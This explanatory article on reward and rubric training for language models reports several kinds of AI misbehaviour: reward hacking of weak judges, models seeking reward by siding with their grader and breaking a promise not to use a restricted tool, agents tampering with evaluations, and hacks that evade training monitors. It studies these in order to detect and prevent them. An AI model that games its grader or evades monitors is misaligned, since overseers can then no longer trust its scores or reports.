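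Clearer criteria would probably remove only some of this disagreement. Physicians disagreed slightly more often on criteria with value-laden wording, but this explained only about 1% of the variation. Missing context or an ambiguous question more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. A builder may therefore gain more by adding the missing facts to a task than by refining its rubric.

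### When the judge misapplies the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical and science questions with rubrics. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same answers but was not used in training. On individual criteria, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority 83% of the time in medicine and 76% in science, while the strong judge agreed 92% of the time in both.

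Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had only just begun to credit. They calculated what share of these new credits, by weight, all three panel members rejected:

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Stayed at 15–21% | Stayed at 19–28% |

These percentages are shares of new credits, not of all criteria, so the 65% means that most of the new credit the model earned from the weak judge in medicine no longer reflected real improvement. HealthBench scores, which came from a separate judge and rubrics, fit this account. With the weak judge, they rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then slipped to 0.277. With the strong judge, they reached 0.319 and stayed close to it. Training larger models against the weak judge didn't help, since the share of rejected credits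 also rose by about 25 points for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

The researchers sorted 53,447 mistaken credits into three types, illustrated here with the tenant's rubric:

| The judge's mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The reply mentions a written request but no forwarding address |
| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The reply says the landlord "still has time" and gets credit for the 30-day deadline |
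| Accepting something related but less precise | 29.4% | The reply discusses deposit law in general and gets credit for the deadline |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

Fan and Yoon showed that language-model judges can give an answer credit for content it doesn't contain. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion, had GPT-5.5 remove everything that satisfied it, and asked the judges to grade the answers again. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. In one of their examples, a patient asks how often to have checkups after receiving a stent and whether this varies by region. The rubric required the model to ask where the patient lived. The model only noted that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gave it credit.

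The panel in the Scale AI study can also make mistakes. Its members agreed with medical and science experts about as well as the strong training judge did, at around 0.8 on the scale where 1 is perfect. They could share some of that judge's mistakes, which would make the rates for the strong judge too low.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, sampled answers, and measured how much less likely the model was to write those answers without the rubric. The difference shrank while training improved the model and stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's scores peaked. The untrained model also did much better when it was given the rubric. In medicine, the panel scored it 0.25 without the rubric and 0.75 with it. Training against the weak judge never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38. These results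 resemble those of guided refinement.

### When the rubric leaves something out

A judge can mark every criterion correctly and still reward a worse answer. If a reply to the tenant gives the right deadline and mentions the written request and the address, but also invents a law that entitles the tenant to triple damages, it loses no points under the rubric above.

Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this by comparing answers from the original model with answers from the version trained on medical questions with the strong judge. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. The same three judge models, without the rubric, preferred the original on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

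| Quality | Original | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, while only 8.6% penalised errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. During training, the share of "include this" criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid this" criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and contained more false claims.

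These are correlations, and nobody has yet rerun the training with more weight on faults to see whether the damage disappears. The judges without the rubric were told to score conciseness and relevance and to pay special attention to false claims, so a reader who wanted an exhaustive answer might agree with the rubric's scores instead. No human readers compared the two models. When the researchers repeated the comparison with HealthBench's questions and rubrics, where 22.5% of the weight penalises faults, the overall rating fell by 0.24 points instead of 1.02.

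Training with the strong judge instead of the weak one cut the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine, and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. The remaining loss has a different cause and needs a different remedy. If stronger judges reject the points the training judge awarded, the builder should replace the judge or make the criteria easier to apply. If they accept the points but still prefer the other answer, the rubric is missing something. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that a rising total score can also hide a decline in some of the qualities the rubric measures, so it helps to track each group of criteria separately.

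### Biases in the judge

Judges can also favour features unrelated to the criteria. Early studies found that judges comparing two answers often preferred whichever came first or was longer. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, repeated such tests in October 2026 with two judges from 2024 and five current ones, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Beyond the changes that occur by chance, swapping the order of the answers changed 37 of every 100 verdicts by one older judge and 21 by the other, but at most 6 by any current judge.

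Length bias has changed direction in some judges. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, while all five current judges penalised it and sometimes rejected the better answer because the researchers had padded it. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) also found that sensitivity to length had fallen sharply since 2023. But *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that Llama and two other judges still favoured longer answers while Claude favoured shorter ones, so builders should test the judge they plan to use.

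Tone and citations still influence current judges. Lukassen and colleagues found that judges often chose the worse answer when the better one was rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, or when an invented citation was added to it. Judges may be right to distrust an invented citation, and the emotional rewrites may also have made the answers less clear. The researchers also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing an explanation. These cost about one thirty-seventh as much as current judges, which makes them attractive for training, but all eight were sensitive to the order of the answers.

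Marking answers one at a time against a rubric prevents bias from the order in which they appear, but it doesn't stop judges from favouring their own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program could check, such as whether code passed a certain test. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when the code was its own as when it came from an unrelated model. GPT-5 rarely made mistakes on this task, so the ratio compares small error rates. For most judges, the ratio was below 2.

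On HealthBench, GPT-5 overrated its own answers by more than 4 points out of 100 relative to a panel, and the small Gemma 4B overrated its own by nearly 11. Two Llama models graded their own answers more harshly than those of other models. Judges were more prone to favouring their own answers on criteria that penalise faults and on those about communication and emergency referrals. A majority vote among judges from five families reduced this bias but did not remove it. Pombal and colleagues expect the bias to speed up reward hacking when a model trains on scores it gives itself, though they did not test this.

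### Remedies tested in 2026

#### Planting a known bias

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which biases a judge has or when the model starts exploiting them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by adding a known bias. One judge marked each answer against the rubric, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer contained a chosen feature: certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular format. The researchers could then track the rubric score and the bonus separately.

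Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. On health questions, it began exploiting the bonus for blessings after 68 steps, the one for certain words after 91, and the one for self-praise after 460. It exploited features sooner if they tended to appear in good answers early in training, probably because training was already making them more common. A short trial run without visible problems is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe.

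Training without a planted bias raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for hacking in training logs, using the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores but not the separate bonus. It detected hacking in all six runs, and in five of them it estimated the start to within 16 steps.

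#### Dropping criteria at random

If a rubric always rewards answers for being "well organised", a model can learn to open every answer with the same bulleted summary. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, August 2026), also from Scale AI, makes such tricks less dependable by leaving out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. An answer that beats the others because of a single criterion loses its advantage whenever that criterion is left out, but an answer that is better in many ways usually stays ahead.

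The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with a cheap judge and had a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade it on separate tests:

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, best score | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, best score | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout barely changed the best score, but it slowed the decline afterward. In science, even the runs with dropout ended at least 16 points below their peaks, so stopping at the peak would have helped more. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers was worse still, perhaps because the model was already learning to exploit them. Each setting had only one run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

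Dropout works less well when criteria repeat one another. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of being left out, both disappear only 25% of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a group raises this to 50%, and it improved results at all three model sizes tested.

#### Revising the rubric

Fan and Yoon revise the rubric during training. After each stage, their system uses the model's recent answers to find loosely worded criteria and proposes clearer wording. It accepts a revision only if the new wording brings the judge closer to reference judgments on separate cases and keeps the original requirement. Without these checks, the rubric could drift towards whatever the model already does. For each criterion, the judge also gives separate marks for whether the answer satisfies it, contains the required content and supports it with evidence, and the lowest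 mark counts. Accuracy on a set of medical research questions was 6 to 20 points higher than with an ordinary fixed judge. The method changes several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much the revisions contributed.

*RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for weaknesses in a rubric before training starts. One model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, another confirms that the answer is bad, and a third repairs the rubric, for up to seven rounds. For a question about the capital of France, the first rubric gave full marks to an answer that named Paris but placed it in Asia. Across nine test sets, rubrics written in one go picked the better of two answers 70.1% of the time, compared with 77.1% for the repaired rubrics and 74.0% for the strongest competing method.

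### Advice on writing criteria

These studies mostly trained small open models on medicine and science, with stronger models standing in for human readers, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other work. The mistakes they found are common enough to suggest some practical rules:

| First draft | Better version | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Tells the tenant to ask in writing and give a forwarding address" | Two criteria, one for each action | A judge may give full credit for half |
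| "Considers the patient's location" | "Asks for the patient's location" | A general remark about regions could meet the first version |
| "Explains the deadline" | "States that the deadline is 30 days" | The judge doesn't need to know the law |
| "Well organised" and "clearly structured" | One criterion with a low weight | The model would earn credit twice for the same formatting |
| Nothing about errors | A heavy penalty for inventing a law | Otherwise a false claim costs nothing |

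Mahmoud and colleagues instructed their judges to count a criterion containing "such as" as met if the answer includes any one of the examples. So if an answer must mention three things, each should be a separate criterion.

A judge can penalise false claims only if it can recognise them, so the builder should supply the relevant facts or let the judge look them up. As with other verifiers, the judge should come from a different model family than the generator. The same checks apply whether experts or models write the criteria.

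Before a long training run, the builder can mark a sample of answers by hand to see how often the judge agrees, then delete required content from some of them and check whether the judge stops giving credit for it. The builder can also ask a model to write the worst answer it can that still gets full marks. During training, people or strong judges who haven't seen the rubric should regularly compare the new model's answers with the original model's. If they prefer the original, their reasons will often suggest which criterion is missing.

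## Telling when a rising score no longer means better answers

A medical model trained against a rubric can score higher on it while judges that don't see the rubric rate its answers lower. This is an instance of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975, though the familiar wording dates from the 1990s. From the law alone, a builder can't tell how much a score can be optimised before it becomes misleading, or whether quality then levels off or falls.

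### Measuring over-optimisation

Answering those questions requires knowing the true quality of many answers, and collecting enough human comparisons to measure it is too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a reward model in place of people and treated its score, the "gold" score, as the true quality of an answer. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by marking the one with the higher gold score as better. They then trained smaller reward models on 90% of these pairs, optimised answers against the smaller models' scores, and tracked how the gold score changed.

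They optimised either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n selection, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases, they measured how far the answers had moved from those of the starting model using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the quantity that the drift penalty limits in training on human preferences. For best-of-n selection, it works out as log n − (n − 1)/n. Gao and colleagues used its square root, d, as their measure of distance. As d grew, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. These curves fitted the gain in the gold score:

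best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

In the first curve, α is how fast quality rises at the start and β is how strongly further optimisation counteracts it. Both depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.25 (invented values), best-of-n selection gives:

| Answers drawn | d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
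| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

The peak is at d = α/(2β), where the slope, α − 2βd, is zero. At twice that distance, the whole gain is gone. With this reward model, a builder who draws too many answers mostly wastes money, since it takes 24 million answers to lose the whole gain. With a worse reward model, the gain disappears after far fewer answers. If β is 0.5, the best number to draw is about 6, and drawing 147 leaves the user no better off than drawing one.

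For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The constants differ between the methods, so a distance that is safe for one may not be safe for the other. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence for the same improvement, but the two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy scores.

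The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data for up to 1,000 answers, and the curve then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their scores stayed useful for longer. Training them on more comparisons also helped, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. A larger generator gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its quality peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller one's. A drift penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. It didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence, although Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

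### Why quality falls

Random errors in the proxy cannot by themselves explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve. Choosing answers with high scores then selects partly for quality and partly for luck:

expected true gain = proxy gain × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, the true gain is half the proxy gain. The score exaggerates the improvement, but more optimisation still improves the answers.

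Gao and colleagues think quality falls mainly because optimisation produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were better in every training comparison, the reward model may learn that length is always good. A tenant asking about a deposit may well prefer three paragraphs to one sentence, but probably wouldn't want ten pages.

Builders can then collect fresh comparisons of the new answers and retrain the reward model. According to the fitted curve for reinforcement learning, splitting the same total distance d into k rounds adds βd log k to the true gain. With β = 0.25, four rounds would add about 0.35d. This assumes α and β stay the same in every round, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

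Their experiment also leaves out any difference between the labels and what people want. A person can prefer an answer that only looks right, and a gold score based on that person's choices would contain the same mistake. They also warn that the curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which theirs could not.

### Later measurements

The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined direct preference optimisation and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. It found that the curve used for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not fix over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

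Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their mathematical model, the gain in true quality can never exceed

σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where σ is the spread in the quality of possible responses, K is the divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all responses that could answer a given request. Whichever of the two terms in the brackets is smaller sets the limit. Once K exceeds the second term, moving further from the starting model can't raise the limit and risks over-optimisation.

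Even if every response were relevant to every request (p = 1), 1,000 comparisons would support a divergence of about 7.6, and a million about 14.5. A thousand times as much data therefore raises the limit on quality by only 38%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the relationship with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. For their smallest proxy model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, while a straight line in M explained 57%. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so the data support steeply diminishing returns more clearly than the exact formula. The pattern also held when about a third of the labels differed from the gold model's ranking. But they used no human preferences, and they only selected or reweighted existing answers, without training a generator.

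Builders can also make the reward model harder to exploit. Aouad and colleagues cite methods that combine several reward models or lower a score when it is uncertain. These reduce over-optimisation but don't eliminate it.

### Revision loops can inflate scores too

A model can exploit an evaluator without any change to the model's weights. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had a model edit 23 personal essays for college applications. A second copy of the same model judged each essay, giving advice and marks out of ten for grammar, depth, detail, style and overall quality. The first copy then rewrote the essay, and the loop ran for five rounds. One set of runs used GPT-3.5 for both roles, and the other used GPT-4.

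Pan and colleagues also hired 23 people with a background in the humanities. Three of them marked each essay against the same rubric, and nobody saw two versions of the same essay. A copy of the judge model, which the researchers called the offline judge, also marked each version without seeing the earlier drafts and comments.

With GPT-3.5, the judge in the loop and the human readers gave the original essays similar marks. After that, the judge's marks rose well above the readers' marks, which fell in the last round. Both kept raising their marks only for grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the judge's marks were still too high, but the readers' marks also rose in the later rounds.

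The judge's marks seem to have drifted from the human marks more because the writer and judge shared a conversation than because they were the same model. When both saw the same number of earlier rounds, the judge's marks differed from the human ones, and the gap was larger with three rounds than with one. When one saw more rounds than the other, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that the writer and judge misread the rubric in the same way because they are the same model. This is probably only part of the explanation, since the offline judge was also the same model and its marks stayed close to the human ones.

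These models are old and the loop was short, so the size of the effect may be different for current models. But verifiers in more recent revision loops have also given higher scores while accuracy stayed the same. A builder can easily reduce the risk by having the judge score each draft in a new conversation.

### Models that pursue the score itself

A model can exploit a flaw in its evaluator without representing the evaluator. For example, it might learn to mark difficult tests as "skip" because this was often rewarded. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied something broader that they call reward-seeking, in which a model forms beliefs about what its grader rewards and acts on them. Such a model may behave well as long as it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

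In one example, a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data shows that a grader rewards even numbers. The model reasons about the grader and answers 4. Such written reasoning is evidence of reward-seeking but a poor way to measure it, because a model can seek reward without writing about it.

Højmark and colleagues, from the safety lab Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed the model's beliefs instead. They fine-tuned a model on invented news articles, papers and textbooks which implied that its grader rewarded one style of code and that somebody else, such as the user, preferred the opposite style. Including both preferences separates the two motives, because a model that learned only what the grader rewards might assume that the user prefers it too. They trained a second copy of the model on documents with the preferences reversed.

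The difference between the two copies is the grader gap. Suppose the styles are for-loops and list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python. The figures here are invented and give the share of programs that use comprehensions:

| What the documents imply | Model that follows the grader | Model that follows the user |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards comprehensions, user prefers loops | 80% | 30% |
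| Grader rewards loops, user prefers comprehensions | 30% | 80% |
| Grader gap | +50 points | −50 points |

The researchers applied this test to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single reinforcement learning run without safety training. Later versions more often sided with the grader over users, developers and an invented EU regulation. When the documents set two of the others against each other, the gaps stayed small and changed little. So training seems to have made the model more sensitive to the grader in particular.

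The change also affected honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then faced a task that it could complete only with that tool. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or task completion. This belief made little difference to the early version's behavior.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method by applying it to a model that Redwood Research, another safety group, had trained to reward hack. That model's grader gap for comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. The gap changed much less in a second such model, which fits Redwood's view that this one had learned to hack less thoroughly.

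The trend may not hold for every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. The result for o3 comes from one training run, and it isn't clear which differences between the models or their training explain the different results.

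Varied training may be one factor in reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), published in December with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, gives a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments (simulated tasks in which the model practises), including reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a separate toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking take over even if it starts out very rare.

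A simplified calculation shows how training in more environments could favour reward-seeking over a trick that works in only one. Suppose the trick starts out a thousand times as common as reward-seeking, each reward makes a strategy 1% more common relative to other behaviour, and training gives 1,000 rewards. If training uses only the environment where the trick works, both strategies grow equally and the trick remains a thousand times as common. If training is split equally among ten environments, the trick is rewarded only 100 times and becomes 2.7 times as common as it was, while reward-seeking is rewarded in all ten and becomes about 21,000 times as common as it was. Reward-seeking then ends up nearly eight times as common as the trick.

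Reward-seeking and doing the intended task well both work across environments, so variety favours reward-seeking only when graders make mistakes that a reward-seeker can exploit. Such mistakes seem to be common. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* put models in four kinds of environment with loopholes and found that the models often learned to exploit them. Outside such experiments, agents have tampered with the evaluations meant to measure them.

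### A monitoring procedure

A builder can watch for these failures during training by comparing the loop's own score with other evidence. Suppose a company is training an assistant for tenants and checks it every 100 steps. In this invented run, the loop's score never stops rising:

| Step | Loop's score | Separate evaluator's score | People who prefer the new model to the original | KL divergence |
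|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 56% | 3 |
| 200 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 63% | 10 |
| 300 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 64% | 23 |
| 400 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 57% | 40 |
| 500 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 49% | 63 |

#### An evaluator that the loop never sees

The separate evaluator's scores must not affect the reward or reach the generator as feedback. The evaluator could be a judge that uses different criteria and comes from another model family, or a program that checks cited laws against a database. Pan's offline judge served a similar purpose in a revision loop. This check catches tricks that work only on the loop's own evaluator, and it takes little enough compute to run often.

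Comparing two evaluators' scores doesn't reveal weaknesses they share. If both give higher scores to confident, detailed answers, an invented law may raise both scores. A reward-seeking model that recognises the test may also do well on it, so a high score may not show how the model behaves when nobody is grading.

If the builder adds a penalty for whatever the separate evaluator finds, that evaluator becomes part of the loop, and the builder needs a new one. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn that penalizing the hacks a monitor detects can reinforce the ones it misses, so a monitor that works early in training may fail later. Their alternative confines what the model learns from detected hacks to a set of parameters that they remove after training. In small models with simple monitors, this prevented hacks,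 including some that the monitors couldn't detect.

#### Blind human comparisons

People should compare answers from the new and original models in random order, without seeing any scores or knowing which model wrote which answer. They will notice faults that no evaluator was built to find, such as a patronising tone or a page of irrelevant advice. In the invented run, their comparisons show a decline after step 300, while the separate evaluator's scores only level off.

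With 100 comparisons, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so the fall from 64% to 57% could easily be due to chance. With 400, the margin is about five points. Raters also miss errors they lack the knowledge to recognise, and they may reward sycophancy.

#### A divergence budget

The builder can set a limit on the KL divergence and stop training, or strengthen the drift penalty, when the limit is reached. This requires no labels and can give a warning before anyone has identified a fault. The limit should come from a trial run with the same method and reward model, since Gao and colleagues found that different methods use divergence very differently. In best-of-n selection, limiting n limits the divergence. For a revision loop, a limit on the number of rounds is a rough substitute.

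A divergence budget misses small changes that do a lot of damage. Suppose 1% of requests are about deposits, and the model goes from giving a certain wrong answer to them 0.7% of the time to giving it almost always. The divergence is about 5 on those requests but adds only 0.05 to the average, which would hardly show in the table. A budget can also raise false alarms, because harmless changes in style increase divergence.

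#### Early stopping

The company should save a copy of the model at every check and keep the last one from before the independent evidence got worse. Here that is the copy from step 300, even though the loop's score is highest at step 500. A reasonable rule is to stop the run only after two or three poor checks in a row, so that one unlucky sample doesn't end it.

Early stopping limits a decline that another check has already detected. It can't fix a bias that was there from the first step or a fault that no check measures. Choosing the best of many saved copies is also a form of best-of-n selection, so the winning copy's score will be slightly too high. The builder should confirm the choice with new requests and new human comparisons.

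#### Reading samples

Someone should also read the answers. The most useful ones to read are probably those with the highest scores, those the evaluators disagree on most, and a random sample for comparison. A reader may notice that every reply now opens with the same summary, or that a program passes its tests by skipping them. Averages can hide these patterns, and people can only write tests for tricks they have thought of.

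Reading replies doesn't reliably catch rare faults. If one reply in 1,000 contains a dangerous mistake, a random sample of 400 has only a 33% chance of including one. Reading replies also can't show why a model behaved well, because an honest model and a reward-seeking one may write identical answers while a grader is watching. Reading the model's reasoning can help, but only if the reasoning mentions the grader. Højmark and colleagues therefore recommend testing saved versions for reward-seeking during training, when the builder can still compare early and late versions of the same model.

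## When no agreed measure of the best answer exists

Blind comparisons and separate evaluators can show that a loop's score has stopped tracking quality, but only if people agree on what quality is. For many tasks they can't settle which answer is best, for one of four reasons:

| Difficulty | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| A best answer exists, but checking it is slow or costly | Choosing the better of two designs for a study of a new teaching method | Running both studies, which takes years |
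| People disagree about what is best | Deciding whether a leaflet for tenants should be short or complete | A way to combine the preferences or to serve them separately |
| One person's criteria conflict, or form during the work | Writing a eulogy that is honest about a difficult man and comforts his widow | Drafts that show the writer what each choice costs |
| The question may be the wrong one | Improving a letter that explains a confusing energy bill, when the company should redesign the bill | Someone who questions the request |

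A faster or more accurate evaluator solves only the problem of slow, expensive checking. It can't determine how much comfort a eulogy should give up for honesty, and a loop could make the letter about the bill clearer every week without anyone noticing that customers need a different bill. The survey by Chen and colleagues leaves open how to choose an objective, because its classification takes each loop's objective as given.

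### Majority preferences can go in circles

Suppose a housing charity has three drafts of its leaflet. Draft A is a checklist, B explains the law in full and C tells the story of one tenant. Three equally large groups of readers rank them:

| Readers | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants | A | B | C |
| Advisers | B | C | A |
| Landlords | C | A | B |

Two of the three groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If a loop starts with A and accepts any revision that a majority prefers, it can move to C, then to B, then back to A, and repeat this forever. Each change wins by two to one, so the loop would record every one as an improvement. This pattern is called a Condorcet cycle. Each group's ranking is consistent, and the cycle appears only when the loop combines the rankings.

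Replacing the readers with a model judge doesn't necessarily help. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that language models' choices between pairs of options also form cycles that no single ranking can explain. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better, as if they came from several groups of readers with different preferences.

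Majority voting isn't the only method with this kind of problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any procedure for combining individual rankings could satisfy a few modest conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* lists them:

- **Social ordering:** the result is always a ranking, never a cycle.
- **Unrestricted domain:** the procedure works for any set of individual rankings.
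- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone prefers A to B, so does the result.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no single person's strict preferences always decide the result.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the order of A and B depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that with three or more options and a finite group of at least two people, no procedure meets all five conditions. Majority voting violates the first. The theorem still allows for disagreements that produce no cycle, and often one draft beats all the others. It also applies only to procedures that use only rankings, which don't show how much each person cares.

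### How a reward model settles disagreement

A reward model trained on human comparisons gives each answer a single number, so it can't represent preferences that form a cycle. In the leaflet example, each draft wins half of its comparisons, so all three would get the same score, just as they would if readers had no preference at all.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the standard method ranks answers by their Borda count, named after an 18th-century voting rule. The Borda count of an answer is its average chance of winning a comparison:

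BC(a) = average over answers b of P(a preferred to b)

A reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks answers in the same order as their average win rates. At the best fit, the average win rate that the model predicts for each answer equals the actual one, and the predicted rate rises with the reward. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn evenly, and a reward model that can give every answer its own score.

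Borda counts break Arrow's independence condition. Suppose 60% of readers prefer draft A to draft B, and someone adds B′, a slightly clumsier paraphrase of B. Readers feel the same about A and B′ as about A and B, and 90% of them prefer B to B′:

| Draft | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against B′ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 90% | 65% |
| B′ | 40% | 10% | – | 25% |

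B now ranks first, although no reader has changed their preference between A and B. The readers who favour A could restore its lead by falsely claiming to prefer B′ to B. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so near-duplicates are a practical problem. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but the builder then has to choose a measure of closeness. They also report that when a reward model can't score every answer independently, which is true of real reward models, it may rank one answer below another even though every rater prefers the first.

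#### Strength of preference

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Low-income students benefit greatly from information about the Pell Grant, a form of US government aid, while the high-income majority would rather read something else. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of students gain 10 points from the information and 80% lose 1 point. Including it would add an average of 1.2 points per student (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1), but 80% of comparisons would favor answers without it, so training would teach the chatbot to omit it.

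When the unrecorded differences between raters affect all answers in the same way, the Borda count ranks answers by their average value. Without that condition, no method can guarantee this ranking from comparisons alone.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average value this can cost. They assume that each user values every answer between 0 and 1 and chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, with the difference in value multiplied by η, which measures how reliably choices follow values. The distortion of a training method is the best achievable average value divided by the average value it actually achieves, in the worst case. If each user makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

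(η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

With η = 5, a user who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time, yet the limit is still about 2.5. To see why, suppose 20% of users value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the other 80% value the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The minority almost always chooses the special answer, while the majority rejects it only 62% of the time because the difference in value is small for them. These effects cancel, so every comparison splits almost exactly 50–50, even though the special answer has an average value of 0.20 and the others 0.08.

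RLHF can do worse than this limit. Without a cap on drift from the starting model, RLHF's worst-case distortion at η = 5 is at most 6.4. With a cap, the worst case can grow exponentially with η. This happens when most comparisons involve an answer the generator hardly ever writes. The reward model then fits those comparisons well and can misjudge the answers the generator usually writes.

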